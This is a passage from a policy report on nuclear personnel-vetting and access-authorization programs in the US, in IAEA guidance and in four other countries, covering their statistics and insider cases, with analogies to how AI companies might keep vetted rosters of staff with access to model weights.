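Participation seems to have been industry-wide when NEI published the 2014 revision, which describes the reactor companies as committed to the manual "as an industry". Current participation is less clear. The NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a draft guide from June, still endorses NEI 03-01, though in its third revision, not its fourth. But neither the guide nor section 73.56 lists the members of PADS or identifies who operates it. The completeness problem therefore recurs, because an outsider can learn the sharing rules in detail but cannot tell whether every plant is connected.

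### Three plants in one year

Suppose Alder Point approves Quill in February, ends her access on March 20 when the refueling is over, and records that she left in good standing. On April 10 she applies to Birch Creek, which belongs to a different company. Her employer has no approved program of its own, so she has gone 20 days without being covered by one.

Birch Creek must get her consent, take an updated personal history and verify her identity. It does not need to call her old employers or repeat the psychological test. Its reviewing official approves her within days, and a manager adds her to the list for the vital area where she will work. Alder Point's vital area list doesn't matter here because it covers different rooms.

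Quill leaves Birch Creek on May 15, again in good standing, and spends the summer at a shipyard. On September 20 she applies to a third plant, Cedar Bluff. She has been away for 127 days, so Cedar Bluff has to check her employment. It may let her in first and contact the shipyard afterwards, provided it finishes within five business days. It can take another five if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing potentially disqualifying from the past five years. If it still has no answer, it must withdraw her access.

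So Quill could spend up to two working weeks inside the plant without anyone having checked what she did over the summer. The NRC allows this for someone who recently passed the full checks. An AI company might not allow it, because copying model weights could take much less than two weeks.

Cedar Bluff confirms the shipyard job in time. In October, one of Quill's earlier employers finally answers a letter from Alder Point and says it fired her for falsifying inspection records. She had told Alder Point that she was laid off. Although Quill left seven months ago, Alder Point must still correct the shared data and inform Cedar Bluff's reviewing official the same day. The official withdraws her access, investigates, and then terminates her access unfavorably.

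Quill was due to return to Birch Creek in November. Birch Creek can no longer admit her, even as an escorted visitor, unless she goes through the full initial process. She has to disclose the termination on her application, and hiding it would be grounds for another denial.

### Protections for workers

Quill has the right to review the information a plant collects about her and to correct mistakes. If a plant denies or unfavorably terminates her access, it must tell her why. She can then submit more information and ask for a review. If she asks in writing, she can see everything relating to the decision, although the plant may withhold the names of its sources.

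The review must be impartial and independent, but it takes place within the management of the company that made the decision. An HRP participant, by comparison, can have a hearing before an administrative judge. Quill has no access during the review, and because other plants must also act on the denial, she could lose a season's work if the review is slow. She may also be able to go to court, and the disclosure rules would let the judge see her file.

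### Audits and the regulator

Each company must have its whole access program audited about every 24 months. If a contractor does some of the screening off site, the company audits that work about every 12 months, and the contract must permit unannounced audits. The auditors must be independent of the people who run the program, and at least one must have practical experience with such programs. They report any problems they find and the causes to senior management.

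Companies that use the same contractor may audit it jointly or accept each other's audits. They must still check whether the shared audit left out anything they rely on. Rival AI companies could do the same with a background-screening firm they all use.

The industry conducts these audits itself. The outside check is the NRC, which can see personal records without the worker's consent and has a right to review any database that holds the shared records. Companies generally keep records of access decisions for at least five years after a person's access ends, so an inspector could get the names of many former staff from the register, although older names might be gone.

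### Who may see the records

A company needs a worker's signed consent to disclose their information, except to the people on a closed list. They are:

- the worker, or a representative whom the worker has named in writing
- representatives of the NRC
- law enforcement officials with a court order
- staff of reactor companies and their contractors who need the information for their work, including audits
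- the presiding officer in a case that the worker has brought
- the people who review denials
- anyone else with a court order

Foreign inspectors are not on this list, even though they can get access to the plants. A reactor company must give unescorted access to anyone the NRC has certified as suitable, and the NRC certifies representatives of the IAEA. An IAEA inspector might therefore be allowed into a control room without having any right to know how the operators there passed their background checks.

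A personnel declaration that drew on these records would therefore need either every worker's consent or a change in the rule. Consent may be easier. Reactor workers already sign a form that lets other plants see their information, and an employer could add an international inspectorate to a similar form. But if workers could lose their jobs for refusing, as they can at a reactor, their consent would not be very free.

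### A lighter program for newer reactors

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial reactors. The American Nuclear Society's article *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* lists "graded security requirements" among the rules' features. One of these requirements is a simpler access program, in section 73.120.

It is for reactors where the company can show that an attack would be unlikely to cause a serious release of radiation. In the NRC draft guide's terms, the plant must have no "achievable target sets", meaning groups of equipment that attackers could realistically disable to cause such a release. The company has to show this without counting on guards or operators to step in.

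eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* gives the requirements. The plant must maintain a list of everyone with unescorted access at all times, and the reviewing official reviews each person's access once a year. The FBI criminal check needs repeating only every 10 years. Applicants do not take a psychological assessment, and colleagues may observe one another by video. The plant must also keep each old list for three years after replacing it, so an auditor could work out who had access on a given day in the past. A staff declaration would benefit from the same requirement.

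Section 73.120 does not itself bar people whom another plant has denied access, or require plants to pass on adverse information the same day. If many companies build such reactors and do not join PADS voluntarily, the register will cover a smaller share of the industry than it does now.

### Foreign workers' immigration status

The identity check has long required plants to validate a foreign worker's claimed immigration status. In February 2026 the NRC published a notice on how to do this, and its draft guide repeats the main points. The plant should use a reliable source other than the worker. It can consult SAVE, a federal database of immigration records, or have a qualified expert examine the worker's documents for forgery. Contractors cannot use SAVE but can do an equivalent check through E-Verify, the government's system for confirming that people may work in the United States.

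SAVE, a government database, may show that a visitor is not eligible for employment even though the person is allowed to conduct business in the country. The NRC responded to this concern by adding a footnote and a paragraph on other ways to validate someone's status. AI companies recruit heavily from abroad and would have the same problem if they relied on one database to decide who belonged on a roster.

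### The pending overhaul

President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to rewrite its regulations, and on June 26, 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed new security rules for reactors. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, argued in an NRC press release that the existing rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". The agency estimates that the whole package, most of which doesn't concern access records, would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years.

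The comment period closed on July 27. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on September 1, lists January 12, 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. At the end of October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations the agency had completed under the president's order.

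Several of the proposed changes would make access records less current. Plants would no longer repeat credit checks, because the NRC thinks criminal checks and colleagues' observations reveal problems better. Supervisors who see a worker often enough to form an opinion would not have to do an annual review. Companies would audit their programs every 36 months instead of 24, and their off-site contractors every 24 months instead of 12. They could discard many records after three years instead of five.

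Other changes would apply only to plants that join a federal monitoring program, such as the FBI's Rap Back service, which notifies an employer when the police arrest someone whose fingerprints are on file. These plants could go up to 10 years between criminal checks and re-approve their vital area lists every six months instead of every 31 days.

There is a strong case for fewer criminal checks, since an alert soon after an arrest is better than a search years later. It is much harder to see why the same alerts justify updating the access list less often. Updates also remove people who no longer need to enter a vital area, and the FBI's alerts don't cover changes like Quill finishing the pump repairs.

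ANS's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the NRC is also retiring eight of its 11 security inspection procedures, including the one devoted to access authorization, and moving their most important parts into two new ones. The NRC says inspectors will still examine samples of work on access control and fitness for duty. If the proposed rule also takes effect, companies will audit themselves less often when the NRC no longer has a separate inspection for access authorization.

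The proposal would keep the rules that make the register work across companies. Plants would still have to keep out anyone another plant had denied access, and pass on adverse information the same day. The closed list of people who may see a worker's records without consent would also stay the same.

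## IAEA guidance and national clearance systems outside the United States

The IAEA publishes detailed advice on vetting nuclear workers, but each state is responsible for its own nuclear security and decides how much of the advice to follow. No international body can order states to vet these workers and inspect the results, as the NRC can with American reactor companies.

### Four layers of advice

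The IAEA publishes its advice in the Nuclear Security Series, which has four layers. The Fundamentals state the purpose of a country's nuclear security system. The Recommendations set out what the system should include, the Implementing Guides explain how to put the recommendations into practice, and the Technical Guidance gives more detail on particular subjects.

Two of these publications matter most for staff lists. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), usually called No. 13, is in the Recommendations layer and also has an older document number, INFCIRC/225. The IAEA guide on insiders, No. 8-G (Rev. 1), is an Implementing Guide.

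Neither is binding, but both carry more weight than ordinary advice. Every draft in the series goes to all IAEA member states for 120 days of comment, and a committee of state representatives must approve it. When the final text says states "should" do something, the IAEA means there is an international consensus that they need to do it or something equivalent.

Many regulators say that their countries follow the spirit of No. 13 but not every word, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit. This is especially common in countries with advanced nuclear industries, where the regulator may set the required result and let the operator choose the method.

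States can still turn the advice into an obligation. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a binding treaty, and a state that adopts the trustworthiness policy in No. 13 partly satisfies two of its principles, on national legislation and on confidentiality. DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, explained when an earlier edition of INFCIRC/225 was current that some bilateral agreements go further and prescribe it as the standard for protecting any nuclear material supplied under them. A country that sells AI chips could likewise require buyers to meet a standard for vetting staff, even if that standard remained voluntary for everyone else.

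### Security guidance and safeguards

The IAEA is also responsible for safeguards, which are easy to confuse with security. Safeguards are inspections and other checks, carried out under a legal agreement between a state and the agency, to verify that the state isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Iran's agreement, for example, has been in force since May 15, 1974, and the IAEA (2026) still reports to its governing board on how Iran carries it out.

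Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA made nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals. Nothing on this scale exists for nuclear security. The IAEA sends experts to review a country's nuclear security only if the country asks. Only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities had requested a review of their physical protection in the previous five years, according to NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026).

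Safeguards and nuclear security work differently because they address different threats. Safeguards exist in case the state is cheating, so an outsider has to do the checking. Nuclear security is mainly about stopping thieves and saboteurs, and the state is responsible for that defense. It would be odd for a state to give an outside body a list of its most trusted people, and the security guidance does not require states to send staff names to the IAEA.

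Staff vetting falls on the security side. Even if Larkfield's government wrote every recommendation in No. 8-G into law, a foreign inspector would still have no right to see the company's roster. The states would have to grant that right in a separate agreement, as they did for nuclear material.

### What the guidance recommends

IAEA Nuclear Security Series No. 13 recommends that each state adopt a trustworthiness policy that determines when and how an employer must assess someone. The policy should be graded, with stricter checks where the possible harm is greater. The state should also consider its privacy laws and the requirements of the job.

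No. 8-G recommends that the operator, besides assessing trustworthiness, verify each applicant's identity, work history and qualifications, and consider random drug and alcohol tests for employees. If someone's circumstances change for the worse, the operator can reduce their access or remove their management duties until it has reassessed them. A person can therefore be off the list temporarily, as in the US weapons programs.

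The IAEA also wants as few people as possible to have access to each designated area. Operators should divide areas, duties, working hours and information so that no one person is likely to have everything needed for a malicious act. For instance, an employee might be able to enter a critical area only during their own shift. An operator that does this will have several short rosters, so a state that wanted to declare "the people with access" would have to specify what those people have access to.

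Anyone who escorts an unvetted visitor should know where the visitor may go, which systems they may touch and what work they may do. However, the IAEA warns that escorting does not protect computer systems well enough. This warning matters for AI companies because an outside supplier's engineer could copy a file with one typed command while the escort sat beside them and noticed nothing.

Operators should record who opened sensitive information, with the date and time, and protect the record from alteration. They should keep track of who holds keys, key cards and other credentials, and review requests for access, including those they refused. They should also restrict access to the equipment that prints badges and the systems that grant permissions, because an insider who controlled them could let somebody in without adding a name to the roster.

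When someone leaves, the IAEA recommends changing passwords, access codes and encryption keys as well as removing their name from the access register, because they may remember a password or have a copy of a key. It also recommends using a non-disclosure agreement to protect what they know.

The IAEA acknowledges that national law may restrict every kind of check before hiring. One country might let an employer read an applicant's medical records while another forbids it. Both could follow the guidance and still produce lists of "trustworthy" people who have passed quite different checks.

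### A new guide on trustworthiness programs

No. 8-G tells operators to assess trustworthiness but gives no criteria for deciding who is trustworthy and no detail on how to manage a program. The IAEA acknowledged this gap in its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2020), a plan for separate Technical Guidance on the subject.

Much of the planned outline covers what an access register would need, including how to transfer an authorization, track suspensions, denials and withdrawals, and restore access. It also covers informed consent, appeals, protection for whistleblowers, and liability for disclosing personal information. Its list of difficult cases includes foreign staff, contractors, students, and organizations that vet people to different standards, all of which AI companies also deal with.

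The plan let states choose how to gather information for an assessment. So even a state that followed the finished guide closely might not make the same checks as another.

The IAEA planned to get the committee's final approval in November 2022 and publish the guidance in 2023, but the World Nuclear Transport Institute lists the draft for final approval with a date of October 2024. A bookseller's catalog later listed the IAEA's *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme for Nuclear Security* (2026) as a 52-page book due on July 31, 2026. According to its summary, the book will cover access to sensitive information and digital assets, including remote access, which is how many AI staff would reach model weights.

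A short, non-binding guide took about six years to go from plan to scheduled publication. An AI agreement could not wait that long for its vetting standard, since the jobs the standard described might have changed completely by then. States could agree on a few basic requirements in the treaty and let a technical body revise the details more often.

### The revision of No. 13

The IAEA is revising No. 13 for the first time since 2011, along with three other top-level documents in the series, according to WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025). The new edition will be the sixth revision of INFCIRC/225.

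NTI thinks the current text says too little about insiders, who were involved in nearly every documented case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. It proposes a new paragraph recommending that states set up documented, regularly reviewed insider threat programs nationally, at individual sites, or both. NTI also wants the revision to draw on INFCIRC/908, a joint statement in which more than 30 countries committed to such programs.

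NTI also wants IAEA guides to specify a minimum set of threats that operators should prepare for when protecting power plants and the most dangerous category of nuclear material. The set would include a well-placed insider, and insiders working with outsiders. An AI company would fall short of that minimum if it planned only for hackers or assumed that its insiders would act alone.

NTI (2026) found that only 26 of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities require nuclear employees to report suspicious activity. A colleague might notice a recent problem that a periodic check would miss, so an unreliable person may stay on the roster longer where reporting is optional.

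NTI's proposals on insiders would strengthen each country's domestic measures without creating an international staff list. NTI recommends that states exchange non-sensitive information about threats, but a list of people with access to bomb material would almost certainly be too sensitive to share.

### Four national systems

The United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and Japan all vet nuclear workers, but they divide this vetting differently between the employer and the state. The table describes their main rules for civil nuclear sites as of 2024.

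| Country | Who decides | What they check | How long it lasts | Where the records are | Moving to a new employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The regulator, after basic checks by the employer | Identity, work history, criminal and security service records; finances at higher levels | Up to 10 years, depending on the level | A central government vetting service | A new employer can ask to take over a valid clearance |
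| Canada | The site operator | Identity, personal history, criminal record, security service assessment | Up to 5 years | With each operator | The new operator decides, and may use a valid clearance |
| Germany | The nuclear authority of the federal state | Identity, police, criminal and domestic intelligence records | 5 years | With each authority | An authority may accept a recent check of the same level or higher |
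| Japan | The site operator | Identity, personal history, the worker's own declarations, interviews | The operator repeats the check periodically | With each operator | The new operator decides |

In the UK, the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require each site to have an approved security plan that specifies which staff need vetting. The Office for Nuclear Regulation must approve those people. Employers do the basic check, which covers identity, the right to work, recent jobs and unspent convictions. More sensitive posts require one of three levels of national security vetting, which the government also uses for its own staff. A Counter-Terrorist Check includes a search of police and security service records. A Security Check adds the person's credit history, and Developed Vetting adds a long interview and inquiries with people who know them. Individuals cannot apply for these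 clearances unless an employer or another organization sponsors them.

In Canada, the company that holds a nuclear site's license decides whom to clear. Under the Nuclear Security Regulations, it must clear a person before authorizing them to enter the protected area of a high-security site such as a power plant. The government contributes information, including an assessment by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. If the company cannot establish an applicant's history for the past five years, the applicant may need criminal record checks from other countries where they have lived. AI companies would need a similar rule, since many of their researchers recently moved from abroad.

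In Germany, the government decides whether nuclear workers are reliable. The Atomic Energy Act requires a reliability check, which the nuclear authority of the relevant federal state carries out with the worker's consent. A separate ordinance sets three levels of scrutiny, depending on the person's access and duties. The authority consults the police, the federal criminal register and the domestic intelligence service, then tells the operator its decision. The checks have continued since the country's last power reactors closed in 2023, because fuel plants and waste stores also need trustworthy staff.

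Japan's regulator introduced trustworthiness checks in 2016 for people who enter a plant's most sensitive areas unescorted or handle secret details of its protection. The operator assesses each worker but cannot look up criminal records, as is the case for all Japanese employers, so it relies heavily on official documents, interviews and what the worker chooses to disclose. A worker who lies carefully is therefore more likely to pass than in the other three countries.

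Neither these rules nor the IAEA's guidance creates an industry database of refusals like the US industry's PADS. The British vetting service comes closest to a central register, but it belongs to the government and covers far more than the nuclear industry.

### What a common standard could require

Suppose Larkfield opens offices in London, Toronto, Munich and Tokyo, each country applies its nuclear vetting rules to AI staff, and 50 people in each office pass. Larkfield could truthfully report 200 vetted employees, but that total would include both 50 people whom a British regulator had approved and 50 in Tokyo whose criminal records nobody had seen.

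Differences in how long checks last would also cause trouble. Suppose an engineer in Munich and another in London both passed their checks in March 2020. By December 2026 the Munich engineer would have needed a new check, while the London engineer might hold a Security Check valid until 2030. Both would be properly listed under local rules, although the London engineer's check would be almost seven years old.

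States could agree more easily on what each roster entry must include than on a single set of checks. If every state had to use the same checks, Japan might have to open its criminal records to employers or check them on the employers' behalf, and Germany might have to give up control over a decision that it reserves for public officials. Each entry could instead include who made the decision, which records they consulted, when they last consulted them and when the clearance expires. An inspector could then see that the Tokyo checks were weaker, and Japan would not have to change its law.

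Such a standard would not show whether the decisions were good. A security service that has contributed to a clearance is unlikely to tell a foreign government what it found. Inspectors could perhaps confirm that a check took place on a certain date, but they would have to take the judgment on trust.

Countries also differ in who already has the names. British and German officials decide each case, so their governments could compile a declaration from their own files. The Canadian and Japanese governments would have to collect the final lists from operators. That adds a step, but inspectors could then compare the government's declaration with company records, making it harder for the state to leave people out than if it held the only complete list.

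Refusals are harder to share than approvals. If Larkfield's Toronto office turned down an applicant for lying about a previous job, its Munich office might never hear of it. The company could ask applicants to consent to sharing between its offices, as reactor workers in the United States do. Rival companies in different countries could share refusals only under privacy rules that all the governments accepted, and applicants would need a way to correct a mistake in every country that had received it.

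## How well the nuclear programs have worked: statistics, audits and insider cases

Most of the public evidence on how well these programs work comes from the United States. Much of it consists of counts of people who hold certification, lose it or fail a drug test. These counts are a good measure of a program's activity but a poor guide to how much harm it prevents, because nobody can count the thefts that would have happened without it.

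### How many people the programs cover

At the end of 2016, 10,603 people in the US armed forces held PRP certification, according to *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Air Force had 5,919 of them, the Navy 3,880, the Marine Corps 693 and the Army 111. Another 36,464 Air Force guards came under a separate reliability program, Arming and Use of Force, which sets the standards for carrying a gun on duty.

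In 1990 the PRP covered about 66,500 people, according to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), so it seems to have shrunk by 84 percent in 26 years. Cuts in nuclear forces explain some of the drop, but by February 2016 the Air Force had also stopped requiring PRP certification for its guards, because too few qualified under both programs. Adding the 36,464 guards back to the 2016 count would overcorrect, since many work at bases without nuclear weapons.

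A government could truthfully declare either 10,603 or 47,067 people, depending on which programs it included. Another state comparing declarations from different years could mistake a change in the rules for disarmament.

### Who loses certification

GAO found in its 1992 review that the services had permanently decertified less than 4 percent of PRP members a year in the preceding years. With 66,500 members, that is at most about 2,660 people a year. The reasons included substance abuse, negligence, serious criminal convictions and poor physical or mental health.

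Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) covers removals from one of the two Energy Department programs that later became the HRP. Between 1992 and 2000, conduct that cast doubt on someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability generally accounted for less than 5 percent of each year's removals. Most of the other people removed had retired, run into paperwork delays or held jobs that the department had reclassified. The 5 percent figure isn't comparable to GAO's 4 percent, because it is a share of the people removed and GAO's is a share of everyone in the program.

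An AI company's figures would have the same weakness if they didn't include the reasons for each removal. If Larkfield reported only that it had taken 40 people off its roster, an outsider might assume all 40 were suspected of spying when 38 of them had changed jobs.

Even removals for cause are hard to interpret. A high rate could mean that supervisors are alert or that the unit recruits badly, and a low rate could mean that the staff are reliable or that nobody is checking. GAO reports that in early 2016 the Air Force reviewed 3,167 guards who had been rejected for the PRP or removed from it, and found that 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, could now qualify. Some people's medical problems may have resolved, and the Defense Department had dropped some grounds for exclusion, such as a decline in job performance after hypnosis. The Air Force was also short of qualified guards, so it had a reason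 to be lenient. The result shows that the number of removals can't be used as a count of dangerous people, though it doesn't prove that the original decisions were wrong.

### What auditors found

GAO's auditors visited four nuclear sites for the 1992 review. At one site, they read 54 personnel records and found six people who had used drugs before joining the service. One of the six had a personnel record with no details of the drug use, but the medical file showed two admissions of using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. The files didn't include the certifying officials' reasons for approving any of the six, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the approvals were reasonable.

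At some sites the monitors who ran the program had no formal training. The Army repeated background investigations every five years for everyone in a critical position, the Air Force repeated them only for military personnel in those positions, and the Navy didn't repeat them at all. A contractor had identified most of the review's concerns in 1989, and by 1992 the Defense Department was drafting new rules to deal with them.

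In 2014 the defense secretary ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces after a series of incidents, and they found the reliability programs too complicated. Inspections were so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on preparing for them. Inspectors now spend less time on records and more on asking people what they would do in a hypothetical case. This is probably a better test of whether a unit understands the program, but it would suit foreign inspectors less well, because they would have to judge a conversation instead of checking a document.

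Inspections can also produce high scores that don't reflect real performance. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes mock attacks on Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. The guards earned ratings of "outstanding" and their employer collected $2.2 million in bonuses. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that managers had been warning the guards about the attacks, sometimes three weeks ahead. An AI company that knows which names an inspector will sample, or when, could likewise prepare its staff files beforehand.

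The newest public inspection figures for civilian plants are also hard to interpret, because a drop in findings could mean that plants improved or that inspectors looked less closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission carried out 184 security inspections in 2023 and formally recorded 168 problems, or findings. In 2025 the totals fell to 162 inspections and 64 findings, which the agency attributes partly to a lapse in government funding that interrupted the work. Findings per 100 inspections fell from 91 to 40. The agency attributes much of the latest drop to fewer problems with cybersecurity, access control and equipment. The figures cover a plant's whole security program, so they are only indirect evidence about its staff lists.

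### What drug tests at reactors reveal

Reactor operators have reported their drug and alcohol test results to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for about 35 years, so these are the most detailed statistics on any of the programs. The table shows the results for 1990 to 1997 from the NRC's *Summary of Fitness-for-Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Years 1996 and 1997* (1998).

| Reason for the test | Tests | Positive | Share positive |
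|---|---|---|---|
| Before granting access | 748,195 | 8,920 | 1.19% |
| Random selection | 874,214 | 2,639 | 0.30% |
| Suspicious behavior or an accident | 5,997 | 1,270 | 21.18% |
| Follow-up after an earlier problem | 28,294 | 408 | 1.44% |

Two-thirds of the positive results came from tests before the plant granted access, so the program kept many people off the access list. Tests for a specific reason were about 70 times as likely as random ones to be positive. In 1997, 27 percent of the tests that followed suspicious behavior were positive, compared with under 3 percent of those that followed an accident. When supervisors and colleagues notice something, they are often right. But random tests found twice as many drug and alcohol users over the eight years, including people whose behavior had not led anyone to order a test.

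The number of positive tests depends heavily on how many tests the plants do. In 1994 the NRC halved the rate of random testing, from 100 percent of the workforce a year to 50 percent. Positive random tests fell by about a third, from 341 in 1993 to 223 in 1994, but the share of tests that were positive rose from 0.23 to 0.28 percent. The lower count is therefore not evidence that drug use fell.

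A random testing program can only select people who are in its database. One plant left nearly 150 workers out of its random testing pool when it upgraded its software and transferred data from the security database. This could happen without anyone lying or cheating. The entries in the pool were correct, but only a comparison with the security database could have revealed the missing workers.

Attempts to cheat on drug tests, usually by handing in a sample that isn't the person's own urine, account for 25 to 30 percent of the drug testing violations that plants identify each year, according to the NRC. Anyone who cheats successfully is counted as having passed. The NRC therefore wants to let plants use saliva tests more widely, because a collector can watch a person give saliva without invading their privacy.

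Plants also test the laboratories by sending them samples with known contents, disguised as workers' samples. These tests turn up unsatisfactory work every year, and some laboratories have missed drugs that were in the samples. This is a rare case of a program measuring how often it misses what it is looking for. An AI company could test its background checks in a similar way, by sending its screening firm invented applicants with false job histories and counting how many the firm caught.

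Recent results are harder to find. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Performance Reports* web page, last updated in September 2020, lists annual summaries only up to 2015. In *Performance Monitoring Program*, Condon, Mirick and colleagues (2022) used data from 2016 to 2019 to develop measures for comparing plants, such as the rates of violations in random tests and of attempts to cheat. They point out that violations by reactor operators, guards and supervisors are normally so rare that any substantial increase could be a warning.

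The June 2026 proposal to overhaul reactor security rules relies on these statistics. Contractors test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own employees, so the NRC would cut random testing for most employees to 25 percent a year. Operators, guards and the people who run the testing program would stay at 50 percent. This difference is well established and clear in the 1997 figures. But a positive test is mainly evidence of drug or alcohol use, and more than half of the 1997 positives were for marijuana, so the data provide very little evidence about which group is more likely to contain a thief or a saboteur.

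### Why a good screen flags mostly honest people

Malicious insiders are much rarer than drug users, which makes them hard to find even with a good test. Suppose an AI company screens all 10,000 of its employees, five of whom intend to steal its model weights. The screen catches 80 percent of the malicious employees and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented, and the screen is probably better than any real one.

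| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 500 | 504 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,495 | 9,496 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The screen flags four of the five thieves and about 500 honest people. A flagged employee therefore has about a 0.8 percent chance of being a thief (4 divided by 504). If the company fired everyone flagged, it would lose a twentieth of its workforce and still employ one thief.

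A more accurate screen could still flag mostly honest employees. If it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of honest employees, 100 of the 104 people it flagged would be honest. For even half of the flagged people to be malicious, the company would have to cut the error rate among honest staff to 0.04 percent, or four people in 10,000.

The company could instead give the 504 people a second test of the same quality. On average, that would leave a far more manageable group of about 28 people, three of them malicious. But this assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, and a practiced liar who fools one interviewer may well fool the next. Bunn and Sagan point out that Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests.

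When most flagged people are honest, a flag should usually lead to a closer look rather than dismissal. This is also a reason not to share raw suspicions in an access register. If this company passed all 504 names to its competitors, about 500 honest people could have trouble finding another job.

### Limiting what one person can do

Because screening will miss some people, nuclear sites also restrict what an approved person can do. *Security Self-Assessment Toolkit for Nuclear Materials Facilities* (Noonan, Baweja and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes preventive measures from protective ones. Preventive measures, such as background checks, reduce the number of potential insider threats or their opportunities. Protective measures detect, delay or respond to a malicious act.

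Restricting access is the simplest of these limits. If only 200 of the 10,000 employees can reach the model weights, and the five thieves are spread evenly through the company, the expected number of thieves with access falls from five to 0.1. The benefit would be smaller if thieves look for jobs that give them access, as they may.

A two-person rule forbids anyone from working alone with the most sensitive items. Each person must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If the company paired its employees at random, a thief would have about a 1 in 2,500 chance of getting another thief as a partner, even without screening.

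The rule protects much less well against insiders who choose to work together. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, about 10 percent of insider crimes were conspiracies among insiders. Yet when researchers surveyed nuclear security experts from most of the countries with bomb-grade material, none rated such a conspiracy as a highly credible threat. Bunn and Sagan also describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. The robbers took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. Background checks could not have prevented this, because even a completely loyal employee may give in to protect their family.

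### People who had been approved

For each published case, we can ask whether the person who caused harm, or later came under suspicion, was on an approved list, and what no one could have learned from that list. Few nuclear operators publish their insider cases, so these cases come from nuclear weapons units, reactors, biological research and the wider military.

In 1989 several members of the PRP killed themselves or other people. GAO describes two cases from a Navy report. One serviceman killed himself while on guard duty. He had talked to colleagues about suicide and reincarnation, but they told no one in charge because he was always joking. In the other case, a man killed three people and then himself. His peers knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and had said he would have no problem killing someone. The Navy concluded that continuing evaluation had clearly failed.

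Nautilus Institute reports that Abrams counted four violent cases within one year among PRP members at the Bangor submarine base: a suicide, a murder-suicide and two murders. Some of these cases may overlap. The roster correctly listed these people, since officials had certified them and nobody had withdrawn the certification, but it did not show what their colleagues already knew. An official responsible for nuclear matters told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems through reports from peers. The directive in force at the time did not require such reports.

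The reactor industry did require them, and the result was similar. Authorities in Yemen arrested Sharif Mobley, an American, in March 2010 as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. He had worked as a laborer at six US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, according to the NRC Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program*. Bunn and Sagan say five, perhaps because they count the neighboring Salem and Hope Creek plants as one. He had unescorted access, but not to vital areas.

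At work, Mobley called non-Muslim colleagues infidels and warned members of his union about what would happen if a holy war came. Apparently none of them reported it. Each plant could have checked its records, found that he had left the previous plant in good standing and let him in. A shared register can pass on a clean record from a workplace where nobody reported concerns. After members of Congress asked for an investigation, the NRC's inspector general reviewed the agency's oversight of access.

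Bruce Ivins was a senior anthrax researcher at the US Army's main biodefense laboratory, which operated under a different system from the nuclear one. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence suggests that he mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. They think he was trying to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in his own vaccine work, and probably did not intend to kill anyone. Checks for terrorist links would not have found any. Ivins eventually lost his access to the anthrax laboratory over safety violations, the Nautilus Institute reports, and his declining mental and physical health probably contributed to them. A list of approved researchers would have shown that he was trained and authorized to handle anthrax, but not that his judgment was failing.

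In 1992, Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian nuclear site in Podolsk, where he had been a trusted employee for years. There may have been nothing to find when the site hired him. Employees who become a threat after joining are probably more common than those who join intending to do harm, so the results of a check at hiring go out of date.

The last case is the most useful for anyone designing a register, although it did not involve a sensitive-access list. In November 2009 Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas. He had defended suicide bombers to colleagues for years and had exchanged emails with a foreign terrorist.

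Bunn and Sagan explain that the Army kept two sets of records on Hasan. The local files were detailed, but the Army destroyed them whenever an officer moved. The evaluation reports that followed him from post to post contained only yes-or-no answers and a rating for promotion, and they were all positive. When counterterrorism officials in Washington looked into the emails, they read only the evaluation reports. They didn't interview Hasan or his colleagues, and they concluded that he was doing research.

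An official who consults an access register, or a foreign inspector who reads a declaration, is in much the same position as those officials in Washington. They would see only the brief record that one organization passed to another, while the worrying details would be in a local file or in the memories of the person's colleagues.

### Why organizations miss warnings

Colleagues had seen warning signs in most of these cases. Bunn and Sagan argue that organizations overlook such signs partly because managers of a carefully selected workforce like to believe that disloyalty is a problem for other employers. Removing someone also takes time and causes trouble, while a good review lets a manager pass a difficult employee on to another unit. Soldiers call this being "packaged for export". In Hasan's case, the Army was also short of psychiatrists, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim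 for his political statements would look like discrimination.

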